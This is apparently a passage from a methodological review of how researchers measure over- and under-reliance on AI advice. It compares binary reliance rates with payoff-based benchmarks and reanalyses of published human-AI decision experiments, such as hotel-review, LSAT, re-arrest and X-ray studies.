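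Wu and colleagues call the part of the loss that such a correction would remove "optimization loss", and the remainder "belief loss". Their method, applied to the choice between one's own answer and the advice, gives Person 3 an optimization loss of 2.11 and no belief loss. Persons 1 and 2 have only belief losses, of 0.11 and 0.89, because an ideal chooser who knew only their choices would not change any of them. More information about the cases might help Person 2, but Person 3 already has enough and needs to find out why they choose the opposite of what it supports.

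This method is limited when people can choose only between two options because, as Wu and colleagues point out, different beliefs can then lead to the same choice. Person 2 follows the AI in both the 90% and the 10% cases, and these choices do not show whether they failed to see a difference or saw it and ignored it. Asking people how likely they think the AI is to be right would help distinguish these two explanations.

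### Only two answers to choose from

Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that people do not always choose between their own answer and the AI's. When the answer is a number, for instance, people can settle on a value in between.

The restriction matters even on two-answer questions, because people sometimes reject an answer that they and the AI share. In one of the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, orthopaedists reading spinal X-rays corrected 10 of the 14 errors they shared with the AI. They also abandoned 16 of the 177 right answers the AI had confirmed. The ideal chooser in Guo and colleagues' framework can do neither, but the person's payoff reflects both. Abandoning a shared right answer therefore adds to discrimination loss, even though there was no disagreement to resolve. Correcting a shared error reduces the loss and could make it negative.

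The benchmark is thus a ceiling only for people who submit one of the two answers. In the clinician's earlier example, where the stakes were unequal, "healthy" had an expected loss of 1.8 and "ill" only 0.8. If the clinician and the AI both answer "healthy" for that patient, the ideal chooser has to submit "healthy", and a clinician who submits "ill" instead does better.

In later work, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, removed this restriction. Their ideal decision-maker can submit any answer, using whatever the case, the person's answer and the AI's answer together reveal about the truth. They then measure how much a new piece of information could add to what the person's decisions already contain:

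added value = best payoff using the person's decisions and the new information − best payoff using the person's decisions alone

If the added value of the AI's advice is small, either the advice is not useful for the task or the person's decisions already reflect what it contains. If the added value is large, the person could in theory get a higher payoff by using the advice better. In the clinician's case, "ill" can be the better answer under this benchmark even though nobody suggested it.

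The broader benchmark better measures how well a person could have done, but researchers can't use it to determine whether the person followed the AI too often. Its decision-maker can submit any answer instead of choosing between two sources, so there is no ideal level of reliance to compare with the person's own.

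## Estimating the probabilities and setting the payoffs

To calculate lost payoff, a researcher needs to know the answer the person would have given alone, the probability that each source was right, the payoff of each outcome, and the correct answer. RAIR and RSR also depend on the person's own answer and the correct answer, so an error in either answer affects both kinds of measure.

### The person's own answer

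The most direct way to learn someone's own answer is to ask for it before showing the advice, but this can change how much they rely on the advice. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, the radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice recorded 10,560 provisional diagnoses and changed 70 of them. When their diagnosis differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's about 5% of the time.

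The researchers could not calculate this figure for the radiologists who saw the advice immediately. But when the AI flagged a finding, that group reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that answered first. For findings that needed urgent care, the rates were almost equal (67% and 65%), so answering first may matter less when the stakes are high.

Results from experiments with laypeople are also mixed. Fogliato and colleagues cite three experiments. Answering first slightly improved predictions in one, made no detectable difference in another and reduced reliance on wrong advice in the third. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes the effect of the order on decisions as "not entirely clear".

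A researcher can avoid influencing participants by using other people's answers in place of theirs. In their reanalyses of published experiments, Guo and colleagues model the human answer to a question as a random draw from the answers people give to it. But another person's answer may differ from the one the participant would have given.

Suppose 70% of people who see an X-ray without advice answer "fracture" and 30% answer "no fracture". The AI's advice is "no fracture", and a new group of participants ignores it, so 30% of them submit "no fracture". If the researcher randomly assigns each participant an answer from the first group as their initial answer, 70% of them appear to disagree with the AI initially, and 30% of those appear to have followed it. The estimated reliance level is 30%, although nobody relied on the AI.

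Borrowing also replaces a person's own skill with the group's. A specialist who is right to reject the AI's advice may appear to under-rely on it because the average person is less accurate than the AI.

### An upper bound with hindsight

Guo and colleagues use an imagined experiment to explain how to estimate the probabilities. In it, 200 people each predict whether 20 defendants will be re-arrested, first alone and then with advice, and earn $0.50 for each correct final prediction. This produces 4,000 rows of data, and the rational baseline follows directly from the average payoffs in them.

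The rational benchmark is harder to estimate because it requires the probability that each source is right given what the person could see. If the same information appears many times, the researcher can count how often the AI was right in those cases. But a hotel review or a defendant's profile may appear only once, so Guo and colleagues calculate upper and lower bounds for the benchmark.

For the upper bound, Guo and colleagues treat the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. If a profile appeared only once and the AI was right, they set the AI's probability of being right for that profile to 100%. They call this "overfitting", and it gives the ideal chooser hindsight.

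In a hypothetical case, a vet and an AI disagree about 100 X-rays, and the AI is right on 72 of the 80 sharp images and 8 of the 20 blurred ones. The vet follows the AI only on sharp images, which is the best anyone can do knowing only whether an image is sharp. A researcher who treats every image as unique still finds a large loss, because this compares the vet with someone who knows whether the AI is right on each image.

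| | Grouped by sharpness | Every image unique |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (right answers) | 80 | 80 |
| Benchmark (right answers) | 84 | 100 |
| Unit | 4 | 20 |
| The vet's total loss, in units | 0 | 0.8 |

When every image is unique, the ideal chooser is right every time, because one of the two answers is always right and the chooser can tell which from the data. The whole 0.8 counts as discrimination loss, because someone with hindsight could have followed the AI 80 times, as the vet did, and been right in all 100 disagreements.

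Hindsight also removes the distinction between situation A, which was nearly a toss-up, and situation B, which was lopsided. If a right answer earns one point, the estimated gap between the two sources is 1 when only one was right and 0 when both were right or both were wrong. In the earlier example, following the AI had an expected loss of 0.04 points in A and 0.80 in B. If the AI turns out to be wrong, both losses are 1 under the upper bound.

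Averaging over many cases preserves some of the difference between A and B. In 100 disagreements of each kind, someone who always follows the AI appears to lose 52 right answers in A and 90 in B, while the true losses are 4 and 80.

The upper bound can make a sound policy look like over-reliance. If the AI is right in 80 of 100 disagreements that nobody can tell apart, the best policy is to follow it every time. But an ideal chooser with hindsight follows it only in the 80 cases where it was right, so the ideal reliance level appears to be 80%. A person who always follows the AI therefore appears to over-rely on it, as they would under outcome grading.

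Collecting more answers to the same questions doesn't solve the problem if each question has a fixed answer. One of the experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed used multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. If 1,000 people see the same question and the same advice, the AI is right in all 1,000 rows of data or in none. Repetition can give a probability other than 0 or 1 only when cases that look the same can have different correct answers, like Fok and Weld's two loan applicants.

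### A lower bound from groups of similar cases

For the lower bound, Guo and colleagues group the cases with k-means, a method that divides data into a chosen number of groups (k) whose members are numerically close. They then find which source does better in each group and have the ideal chooser follow that source. An ideal chooser who knew the true probabilities could always ignore the extra detail and follow the same policy, so the true benchmark cannot be lower than what this policy would actually earn.

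However, this guarantee applies to the policy's true payoff, and an estimate of that payoff from small groups can be far too high. Suppose the AI and the person are each right in half of all disagreements and nothing distinguishes one case from another. The ideal chooser should then be right 50% of the time, but it appears to do better if the researcher sorts the cases into arbitrary groups and picks the source that did better in each.

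| Cases in each group | Apparent accuracy of the ideal chooser |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 4 | 69% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 100 | 54% |

To limit this error, Guo and colleagues randomly split the data into a training set and a test set. They form the groups using the training set and check whether the estimated payoff is similar in the test set. Adding groups brings the estimate closer to the benchmark but widens the difference between the training and test estimates, so they choose a number of groups that balances these effects.

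If 200 people all see the same 20 defendants, a random split of the 4,000 rows will almost certainly put every defendant in both the training set and the test set. A researcher could then give each defendant a separate group and predict every outcome in the test set, because the same outcomes are in the training set. Keeping all the rows about a defendant in the same set would prevent this.

Guo and colleagues used the upper bound for their main results and checked their conclusions with the lower bound. The lower-bound figures show how much of a loss comes from hindsight.

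### Which grouping is fair?

Changing the groups can change which source a person should have followed. Suppose 10 of the vet's 20 blurred images show a front leg and 10 show a hind leg, and the AI is right on 2 of the front legs and 6 of the hind legs. The vet has to decide about a blurred image of a hind leg.

| How the researcher groups the images | AI's estimated chance of being right | Better source | Expected loss from choosing the other | Benchmark (right answers out of 100) |
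|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 80% | AI | 0.60 | 80 |
| By sharpness | 40% | Vet | 0.20 | 84 |
| By sharpness, with blurred images also split by leg | 60% | AI | 0.20 | 86 |
| Each image separately | 100% or 0% | Whichever was right | 1 | 100 |

A vet who rejects the advice makes a serious mistake under the first grouping, the best choice under the second and a minor mistake under the third.

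Groups that are too coarse leave out information the person had, such as how confident they were in their own answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes 206 trials in which 27 participants first gave a different answer from the AI's. Greater confidence in the first answer was associated with lower odds of adopting the AI's (odds ratio 0.58). The analysis controlled for whether each answer was right, so it suggests that people use their confidence, but it doesn't show whether confidence is a good guide. If it is, a researcher who groups cases only by their features will count some sensible refusals as mistakes. Collecting confidence ratings and including them in the grouping would help.

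A researcher who uses groups that are too fine will blame people for missing patterns they had no way to learn. The vet can see that an image shows a hind leg, but may have had no chance to learn that the AI does better on those. Even the researcher has only ten blurred images of hind legs to learn this from.

A fair grouping therefore uses features that the person could see and could have learned to connect with the AI's accuracy through instructions, practice or feedback. A finer grouping can still help estimate how much decisions might improve with better training, but doing worse than the best result possible under that grouping is not evidence that someone chose badly.

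The researcher may also use more detail because, on a yes-or-no question, the two answers alone allow only two kinds of disagreement. For an experiment with hotel reviews, Guo and colleagues included the text of each review because the answers alone gave too few combinations for a meaningful benchmark.

Researchers can also make the standard fairer by telling participants the probabilities. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) estimated how likely the participant and the AI each were to be correct in a given case, and used the estimates to guide participants. One version of the system displayed both estimates. The guidance reduced over-trust without causing under-trust. If participants see the estimates, researchers can judge their choices by the same figures, provided the estimates are accurate.

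### Ranking the cases and estimating uncertainty

Any hindsight in the probabilities carries over into the ranking that Guo and colleagues use to find the best payoff at a person's own reliance level.

Their published pseudocode also wrongly ranks all of the person's trials, including those where the person and the AI agree. Suppose a participant disagrees with the AI in 6 of 20 trials. The AI is right in 3 of those 6, and the participant follows it in 5. With the upper bound, the 3 trials where the AI is right rank first, and the 14 agreements rank next because the AI's advantage in them is zero. An ideal chooser who takes the first five trials therefore never accepts wrong advice, and the reliance loss is zero. If the list contained only the 6 disagreements, as the definition of the reliance level implies, the ideal chooser would have to accept wrong advice twice. Researchers who reuse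 the method should leave out the agreements.

Guo and colleagues estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap. They repeatedly draw random samples of rows from the data, recalculate every quantity for each sample and measure how much the results vary. Drawing single rows treats a person's 20 answers as answers from 20 unrelated people. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.1, the true standard error of an average is about 1.7 times the one this method gives. Fogliato and colleagues instead resampled whole participants, which accounts for the correlation. Neither method removes hindsight from the upper bound, because every sampled row still contains its outcome.

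### Choosing the payoff

In an experiment, the payoff could be the bonus that participants earn, the harm that similar errors do in the real world, or either of these minus the participant's time and effort. Whether a choice counts as over-reliance or under-reliance can depend on which payoff is used.

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) gives an example in which people use an AI's prediction to decide whether to book a flight. The paper was later published as *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*.

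| | Flight on time | Flight delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Book | +$0.50 | −$1.00 |
| Don't book | −$0.50 | +$0.80 |

Under the payoffs in the table, a participant should book only if the probability of a delay is below about 36%. In a simpler version, each wrong decision loses $0.50, and the threshold is 50%. If a researcher paid participants by the simpler rule but judged them by the table, booking at a 40% probability of delay would count as a mistake even though it was the better choice under the rule that set their pay.

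Hullman and colleagues therefore recommend using the same payoff to reward participants and to judge them. They make an exception for experiments in which participants report probabilities and earn the most, on average, by reporting what they believe. The researcher can calculate from those reports which choice the participants' beliefs would support under a different payoff.

Measuring loss with the participants' bonus is fair to them, but the bonus may poorly reflect the harm that errors do outside the experiment. Missing a fracture might reduce a participant's bonus by 50 cents, while the same error in a hospital could leave a patient unable to use a leg. The researcher can recalculate the loss with a real-world payoff to estimate how much harm the same choices would do, but people might choose differently if a patient's health were at stake.

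### The cost of checking

Checking advice also takes time and effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh this effort against the benefit of a right answer. They had 114 people solve difficult mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Each participant could earn $0.01 per correct maze in one half of the experiment and $0.50 in the other. Participants accepted wrong advice less often when the bonus was larger.

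Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and a ten-second check catches every error. Checking raises the expected bonus by 5 cents if a correct maze earns $0.50, but by only 0.1 cents if it earns $0.01. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid participants in several of their experiments $4 for 20 minutes, or about 3.3 cents for ten seconds. A participant who values their time at that rate should check when the bonus is $0.50 and accept the advice unchecked when it is $0.01. If the researcher leaves time out of the payoff, accepting the advice unchecked for the $0.01 bonus looks like over-reliance.

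Effort is harder to value in money than time, but Vasconcelos and colleagues did so by offering 76 people a choice between solving a maze with only the AI's prediction for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer credits. They adjusted the lower payment after each choice to find how much each participant would give up for the explanation. For mazes of medium difficulty, people gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted route than for written directions, a difference of about 2 cents in the same currency as the bonus.

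Biswas's measure of regret already includes effort. Whether a researcher should include it depends on whose payoff they want to measure. Someone studying why people skip checks needs to count the participant's effort, but an estimate of harm to patients should include it only to the extent that it takes time away from other patients. Raees and Papangelis note that the value of a decision and the effort it takes both affect reliance and need measuring, but that studies seldom connect engagement or task difficulty to their reliance scores.

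### When a choice counts as a mistake

Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers can call people's decisions flawed only if the experiment gave participants enough information for an ideal decision-maker to work out the best choice. Participants need to know what they can choose, what might turn out to be true, how the researcher will score them and how the information they see relates to the truth.

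In the simpler version of the flight experiment, participants learn that the AI is 80% accurate but not how often flights are delayed. Suppose that 10 of 100 flights are delayed, and that the AI correctly predicts 8 of these delays and 72 of the 90 punctual flights, so it is right 80 times in 100. It predicts 26 delays in total, of which only 8 happen, so a prediction of "delay" is right 31% of the time, while a prediction of "on time" is right 97% of the time. A participant who knows only the 80% figure can't work out these two percentages. A confidence score helps only if it gives the chance that the prediction on the screen is correct.

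Few experiments have met the requirement. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions from tasks with a ground truth. Only 10 of these 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and only 7 clearly used the same payoff to reward participants and to judge them. At least 14 paid everyone a flat amount.

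In the other experiments, if people randomly assigned to use an AI are more accurate than people without it, the researcher can still conclude that the AI improved accuracy. But this doesn't show that the people without it decided badly, given what they knew. The same limit applies to lost payoff and to binary scores when a researcher treats a high over-reliance rate as evidence of poor judgment.

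### Disagreement about values

Some people object that choosing a payoff means taking sides on contested values. Doctors and patients may disagree about how much worse a missed illness is than a false alarm, and a researcher has no special authority to decide. Hullman and colleagues discuss a related criticism, "value collapse", which holds that giving people one clear set of values to pursue can suppress variation in harmful ways. They reply that when a researcher leaves the goal vague, the variation in people's choices doesn't represent any particular set of values. A researcher can study people's values directly, without grading their decisions.

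Binary scores also imply a payoff, so they have the same problem. Counting a missed illness and a false alarm equally is a value judgment, and few doctors or patients would accept it.

Researchers can also report how the verdict depends on the payoff. The clinician who disagrees with the advice "healthy" when the probability of illness is 0.2 should keep their own answer whenever missing an illness is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. People who think a miss is 5 times as bad and people who think it is 50 times as bad can agree that the clinician should reject the advice, though they will disagree about how much worse accepting it would be.

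### When the recorded outcome is not the real one

Even with good probabilities and an agreed payoff, a measure of reliance can be wrong if the recorded outcome isn't what the person was trying to predict. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022) warn in *Under-reliance or misalignment?* that sound decisions to reject advice can then look like under-reliance.

One of their examples is a tool that helps social workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years. Social workers have said they sometimes override it because they care about whether the child is safe now. Similarly, judges sometimes release young defendants whom a tool rates as likely to be re-arrested, because they consider young people less culpable. If the defendant is re-arrested, a researcher who uses re-arrest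 as the ground truth will count the judge's decision as under-reliance.

Using the wrong outcome to measure risk can reverse the result. Suppose that in 100 cases a social worker thinks a child is at risk and the tool predicts "low risk". Fifteen of the children enter foster care, but 45 suffer serious abuse or neglect. Missing a child at risk loses 4 points and an unnecessary investigation loses 1. If we count only the children who enter foster care as at risk, following the tool in all 100 cases loses 60 points and investigating them all loses 85, so following the tool seems better. If we count the children who suffer serious abuse or neglect, following the tool loses 180 points and investigating loses 55.

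| Outcome used as the truth | Loss from following the tool | Loss from investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Foster care (15 children) | 60 | 85 |
| Serious abuse or neglect (45 children) | 180 | 55 |

If the researcher treats foster care as the true outcome, a social worker who investigates all 100 cases appears to have lost 25 points by under-relying on the tool. The same decisions saved 125 points when judged by actual abuse and neglect. More data on foster care would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

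Past decisions can also change the outcome. If a social worker investigates a family at high risk and gets them help that prevents abuse, the record will show that nothing bad happened. A tool trained on such records will underestimate the risk for similar families. A social worker may be right to reject the tool's advice not to investigate, but if the investigation prevents abuse, the outcome will seem to support the tool.

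In other cases the outcome is missing altogether. Lenders can observe whether a borrower defaults only if they approved the loan, and courts can observe whether a defendant reoffends on release only if a judge granted it. A probability estimated from released defendants may not apply to detained defendants, because judges may have detained them over something in court that the data do not record.

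Guerdan and colleagues point out that many laboratory experiments avoid these problems by using simpler tasks, such as predicting house prices or identifying forest cover from images. A measure that works well on these tasks may therefore fail in a court or a child welfare office. They recommend testing measures on data from real decisions and finding out whether people who override a tool disagree with its prediction or with what it was built to predict. If an organisation mistakes the second kind of disagreement for under-reliance, it may press its staff to follow a tool that predicts the wrong thing.

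Expert labels can be uncertain too. The radiologists who labelled Fogliato and colleagues' X-rays agreed only weakly (0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), partly because the researchers deliberately chose difficult images. A finding counts as present if at least 6 of 12 radiologists report it, so a single radiologist's report can change a binary score. A researcher calculating expected payoffs could instead treat the share of radiologists who reported the finding as a rough probability that it is there, so a change from 5 to 6 reports would make only a small difference. This would not help if most of the radiologists made the same mistake.

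## What payoff-based measures found in experiments and simulations

Guo and colleagues applied their measures to three published experiments. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. Bansal and colleagues used several tasks, and the reanalysis covers their law school admission (LSAT) questions. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, asked people to predict re-arrests. (This is a separate experiment from the one with X-rays.)

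| | Fake hotel reviews | LSAT questions | Re-arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 per group | About 100 per group | 531 |
| Cases with advice, per person | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| AI's accuracy | 87% | 65% | About 66% |
| People's accuracy alone | 51.1% | 67% (pilot study) | Lower than the AI's |
| People's accuracy with advice | 61.9% to 74.6% | Higher than either | 57.4% to 57.6% |

The experiments date from 2018 to 2021 and used a classifier that counted words, an early language model and a simple statistical model, all much weaker than current systems. The reanalyses are therefore better evidence about the measures than about how people rely on AI today. Their main results use the upper-bound estimate, which assumes an ideal chooser with hindsight.

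### An AI that people could hardly improve on

Lai and Tan paid participants 5 cents for each review they judged, plus a 40% bonus if they were right. People who saw only the AI's prediction were right 61.9% of the time. Accuracy was 72.5% among people who also saw the most influential words highlighted, and 74.6% among people who instead read that the AI was about 87% accurate. Lai and Tan concluded that people perform better when the AI influences them more, but lose some of their own agency.

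Guo and colleagues found that adding people's answers to the AI's would have helped an ideal chooser only marginally. The AI was wrong on 13% of the reviews. If people were right on half of those, even a chooser who always knew which source was right would have raised accuracy by only about 6.5 percentage points. The best group of participants fell 12.4 points short of the AI alone. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementary performance.

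Participants in every group followed the AI so rarely that, even if they had chosen perfectly when to follow it, their payoff would have been lower than the AI's. The reliance loss alone was therefore greater than 1.

Binary rates can give a different impression. Participants who saw the highlighted words submitted the AI's answer for 78.7% of reviews. This figure, their accuracy and the AI's accuracy together determine how often they followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice.

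| Per 100 reviews | Followed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice (87) | 69.1 | 17.9 |
| Wrong advice (13) | 9.6 | 3.4 |

This group's over-reliance rate was 74% and its under-reliance rate was 21%. Guo and colleagues list this experiment among those in which most of the loss is due to over-reliance under the conventional definition. But this group gave nearly twice as many wrong answers by rejecting correct advice as by accepting wrong advice.

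In the reanalysis, the reliance loss was similar with the highlighted words and the statement of accuracy, but the discrimination loss was smaller with the statement. Guo and colleagues suggest that the statement helped people recognize when the AI was the better source. However, the 87% figure was the same for every review, so people could not use it to tell which predictions were wrong. It might have helped indirectly, if people who knew that the AI was usually right overruled it only when they had a strong reason.

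Two of Lai and Tan's other results suggest caution about that explanation. They falsely told some participants that the AI was only 50% accurate, and these people still followed it more often than people who received no figure. People followed right advice significantly more often than wrong advice in only two groups. One had seen the true accuracy, but the other had seen randomly highlighted words, which contain no information about whether a prediction is right.

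### Over-reliance that cost little

Bansal and colleagues used 20 LSAT questions with four options each. The AI answered 13 correctly, about as many as people working alone. Every participant who received advice saw the AI's answer and confidence. Some also saw an argument for that answer, and others saw arguments for the AI's top two answers. In an "adaptive" version, the second argument appeared only when the AI's confidence was low. The researchers prepared the arguments themselves, with the help of a test preparation book, because they found no automatic method that could produce reasonable ones.

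People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 20.1% higher, in relative terms, than people working alone. Adding arguments produced no significant improvement. People given an argument for the AI's answer did better when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations make people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it is correct.

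Guo and colleagues agree that people relied on the AI too much, since reliance was above the ideal level in every group. But they found that this excess accounted for only a small proportion of the lost payoff. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

This is the clearest real example of binary and payoff diagnoses leading to different remedies. If the main problem is that people accept too much wrong advice, a designer might try to make them more sceptical, for example by showing warnings. But if people lose little by following the AI too often, general scepticism can't gain them much, and it may lead them to reject correct advice as well. Guo and colleagues instead recommend explanations that help people tell when the AI is likely to fail.

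The adaptive version provides some support for the payoff diagnosis. People who saw it agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, as Bansal and colleagues had intended, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Bansal and colleagues suggest two reasons: people still had to find the right answer after rejecting the AI's, and they had to notice the AI's high-confidence mistakes. Bansal and colleagues had therefore reached part of the payoff diagnosis without calculating a discrimination loss.

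The size of that loss is uncertain because an ideal chooser with hindsight would know which seven questions the AI got wrong. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern with their lower-bound estimate, but that estimate is a weak check when everyone answers the same 20 questions.

The finding that over-reliance cost little may also depend partly on the four-option format. Suppose that people working alone have a 67% chance of being right on every question and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. In 20 questions, they would disagree with the AI about 10.5 times:

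| Who is right | Disagreements | Effect of following the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | 4.3 | Gains a right answer |
| Only the person | 4.7 | Loses a right answer |
| Neither | 1.5 | None |

An ideal chooser with hindsight could follow the AI in 41% to 55% of these disagreements and earn the same payoff. If a researcher set the ideal level at 41%, someone who followed the AI 55% of the time would count as over-relying, even though they may not have lost any payoff.

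The participants also probably followed the AI less often than they appear to in the reanalysis, because Guo and colleagues had to use other people's unaided answers in place of the participants' own. Under the same assumptions, a participant who ignored the AI completely would appear to follow it in 34% of disagreements.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Fogliato and colleagues asked participants whether offenders would be re-arrested within three years of release, and how likely this was. Each participant first judged 14 cases with feedback but no advice, then judged 25 offenders with an AI's estimate of the risk. About half the participants saw the estimate immediately. The others answered before seeing it and could then revise their answers.

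People who answered before seeing the AI's estimate ended up closer to it, at 13.3 percentage points away on average, than people who saw it immediately, at 16.1 points. Fogliato and colleagues had expected the opposite. In both groups, yes-or-no predictions matched the AI's 65.4% of the time, and accuracy was almost the same. The researchers concluded that participants did not anchor on the AI's estimates, and that performance was similar whether or not they answered first.

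Guo and colleagues disagree with the second conclusion. In their analysis, answering first lowered the reliance loss and slightly raised the discrimination loss. The number of times people followed the AI was closer to the ideal, but they were no better at choosing when to follow it.

However, their paper is inconsistent about this result. In an appendix, they repeat the analysis with the lower-bound estimate and write that showing the advice immediately "can improve the reliance loss". This may be a slip, because the same appendix states that all conclusions hold under the lower-bound estimate, and the sentence refers to a chart of a different experiment. If it is not a slip, the benefit of answering first depends on giving the ideal chooser hindsight.

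The binary rates show no such benefit. If the AI was 66% accurate in both groups, the matching rates and accuracies imply that each group had an over-reliance rate of about 62% and an under-reliance rate of about 33%. Guo and colleagues point out that the rational baseline was slightly higher for people who saw the advice immediately. The AI was the better source in this experiment, so it was presumably a little more accurate on the cases that this group happened to see. Adjusting for this makes sense, because the same accuracy is a worse result on easier cases, but the difference between the groups could still be due to chance.

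The reanalysis also compares people's probabilities with their yes-or-no predictions, using the same payoff for both:

payoff = 1 − (answer − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if police re-arrested the offender and 0 if they did not. People predict it with a yes (1), a no (0) or a probability in between. Guo and colleagues conclude that people do better when they give probabilities. Some of this advantage comes from the scoring formula, because always answering 50% earns 0.75, while guessing yes or no at random earns 0.5 on average. Comparing answers with and without advice is more informative. The advice improved people's probabilities but left their yes-or-no predictions about as good as they were without it.

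Fogliato and colleagues had found a related inconsistency. Participants predicted re-arrest in 26% of the cases where they put its chance below 50%, although the bonus rewarded accurate predictions. If they had predicted re-arrest only when their own estimate was above 50%, their accuracy would have risen from 57.6% to 59.2%. That is still well below the AI's accuracy, so most of the shortfall came from the estimates themselves.

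### Losses from rejecting good advice

Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets containing more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The datasets include those from the hotel-review and re-arrest experiments and from two tasks in which Bansal and colleagues had people classify beer and book reviews as positive or negative. Berger and colleagues compared accuracy, which is equivalent to payoff if all errors are equally bad, and did not calculate an ideal chooser's expected payoff.

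When people disagreed with the AI and it was right, which happened in 21% of all cases, they adopted its answer 34% of the time. When they disagreed and it was wrong, which happened in 13% of all cases, they kept their own answer 80% of the time.

| Per 100 cases | Right answers gained | Right answers lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people did | 7.1 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| Always following the AI | 21 | 13 | 8 |

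People missed about 14 right answers by rejecting good advice and lost fewer than 3 by accepting bad advice, so under-reliance was about five times as damaging as over-reliance. This pattern varied by task, though. Berger and colleagues found that people judging hotel reviews could have improved their accuracy substantially just by accepting more advice, which agrees with Guo and colleagues' reanalysis. People judging book reviews were right 88% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI, and had almost no bias towards accepting or rejecting advice. To improve, they would have needed to get much better at telling right advice from wrong, and explanations did not consistently help them do this.

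Berger and colleagues also found no systematic difference in how more and less accurate people used the AI's advice, even though less accurate people had more to gain from it.

Berger and colleagues also tested a procedure in which nobody sees the AI's advice. One person and the AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this by combining answers that people had given without advice. The second person gave the AI's answer in 71% of disagreements where it was right, but also in 53% of those where it was wrong. People who received the AI's advice accepted it in only 20% of disagreements where it was wrong.

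This procedure was more accurate than giving people advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall, because the AI was right far more often than it was wrong. A researcher who looked only at how often wrong AI answers got through would still reject it. The accuracy figures do not subtract the second person's time, as a full payoff would have to. The procedure required that time in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

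### Over-reliance and regret in a simulation

In experiments with real participants, researchers have to estimate how likely the AI was to be right. In a simulation they set the probabilities themselves, so they can calculate regret without judging decisions in hindsight.

Biswas simulated 400 users who each face 100 tasks. For each task, a user can solve it alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or check the answer first. Users differ in ability and usually choose the option that looks best given their beliefs about the AI. They learn how good an answer was if they check it, but accepting it unchecked teaches them less and gives them a slightly too favorable impression of the AI.

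Biswas compared a good AI with a poor one on easy and hard tasks. The table gives averages over the last 10 tasks in 20 runs.

| | Over-reliance | Regret | Accuracy | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI, easy tasks | 0.032 | 0.148 | 0.932 | 0.932 | 0.139 |
| Good AI, hard tasks | 0.119 | 0.441 | 0.843 | 0.985 | 0.045 |
| Poor AI, easy tasks | 0.071 | 0.061 | 0.816 | 0.844 | 0.285 |
| Poor AI, hard tasks | 0.280 | 0.167 | 0.519 | 0.869 | 0.264 |

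On hard tasks, over-reliance was more than twice as high with the poor AI, but regret was more than twice as high with the good one. The two measures also ranked the AIs in opposite order on easy tasks. The choice of measure would therefore change which users a designer identified as most in need of help.

The measures can give different results because the over-reliance score compares an unchecked answer with a perfect one, while regret compares it with the best option the user had. The over-reliance score therefore tends to rise as the AI gets worse. If a poor AI's answers score 0.5 on average, and both checking them and working alone would give less after subtracting effort, accepting them unchecked produces an over-reliance score of 0.5 but no regret. If a good AI's answers score 0.85 on average, and checking them would give 0.95 after subtracting effort, accepting them unchecked produces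 a lower over-reliance score of 0.15 but a regret of 0.10.

Biswas explains the results for hard tasks in a similar way. Users with a good AI defer to it too much, while those with a poor AI lose little by accepting its answers because they would also do badly alone. But this does not fully explain the reversal. In the model, a user's chance of solving a task alone depends on their ability and the task's difficulty, not on the AI, so users with the good AI would do just as badly alone.

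The regret of 0.441 is also hard to explain. With an accuracy of 0.843, users could gain at most 0.157 from better answers, so at least 0.284 would have to come from avoidable effort. Yet checking lowers the payoff by at most 0.20 per task at the model's default setting, and these users seldom relied on themselves. The table shows that over-reliance and regret can rank situations in opposite order, but the cause of the reversal in these runs is unclear.

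The simulation also cannot show how often such reversals happen outside it. Biswas did not fit the model to data from real users and presents it as a way to find which mechanisms are sufficient to produce a pattern. To estimate the effect's size in a workplace, a researcher would need to record how often people check the AI's answers, how much effort checking takes and how many errors it catches.

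Biswas also tested a version in which users could see how others used the AI, and seeing others accept answers unchecked made them more inclined to do the same. With the poor AI on hard tasks, users checked only 4% of the time, with an over-reliance score of 0.49 and a regret of 0.22. One of several remedies Biswas tried was to make other users' checking visible. Everyone then checked, which reduced over-reliance to zero and regret to 0.07. Some regret remained because checking isn't always worth the effort. This remedy had an advantage, however, because Biswas set the influence of visible checking more than three times as high as that of visible unchecked use.

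Making checking easier raised the share of tasks on which users checked from 4% to 12%, but regret rose slightly, to 0.24. Regret can rise even if nobody's payoff falls, because easier checking improves the best available option, and users who still accept answers unchecked fall further short of it. Researchers who test such a remedy should therefore report the payoff as well as regret.

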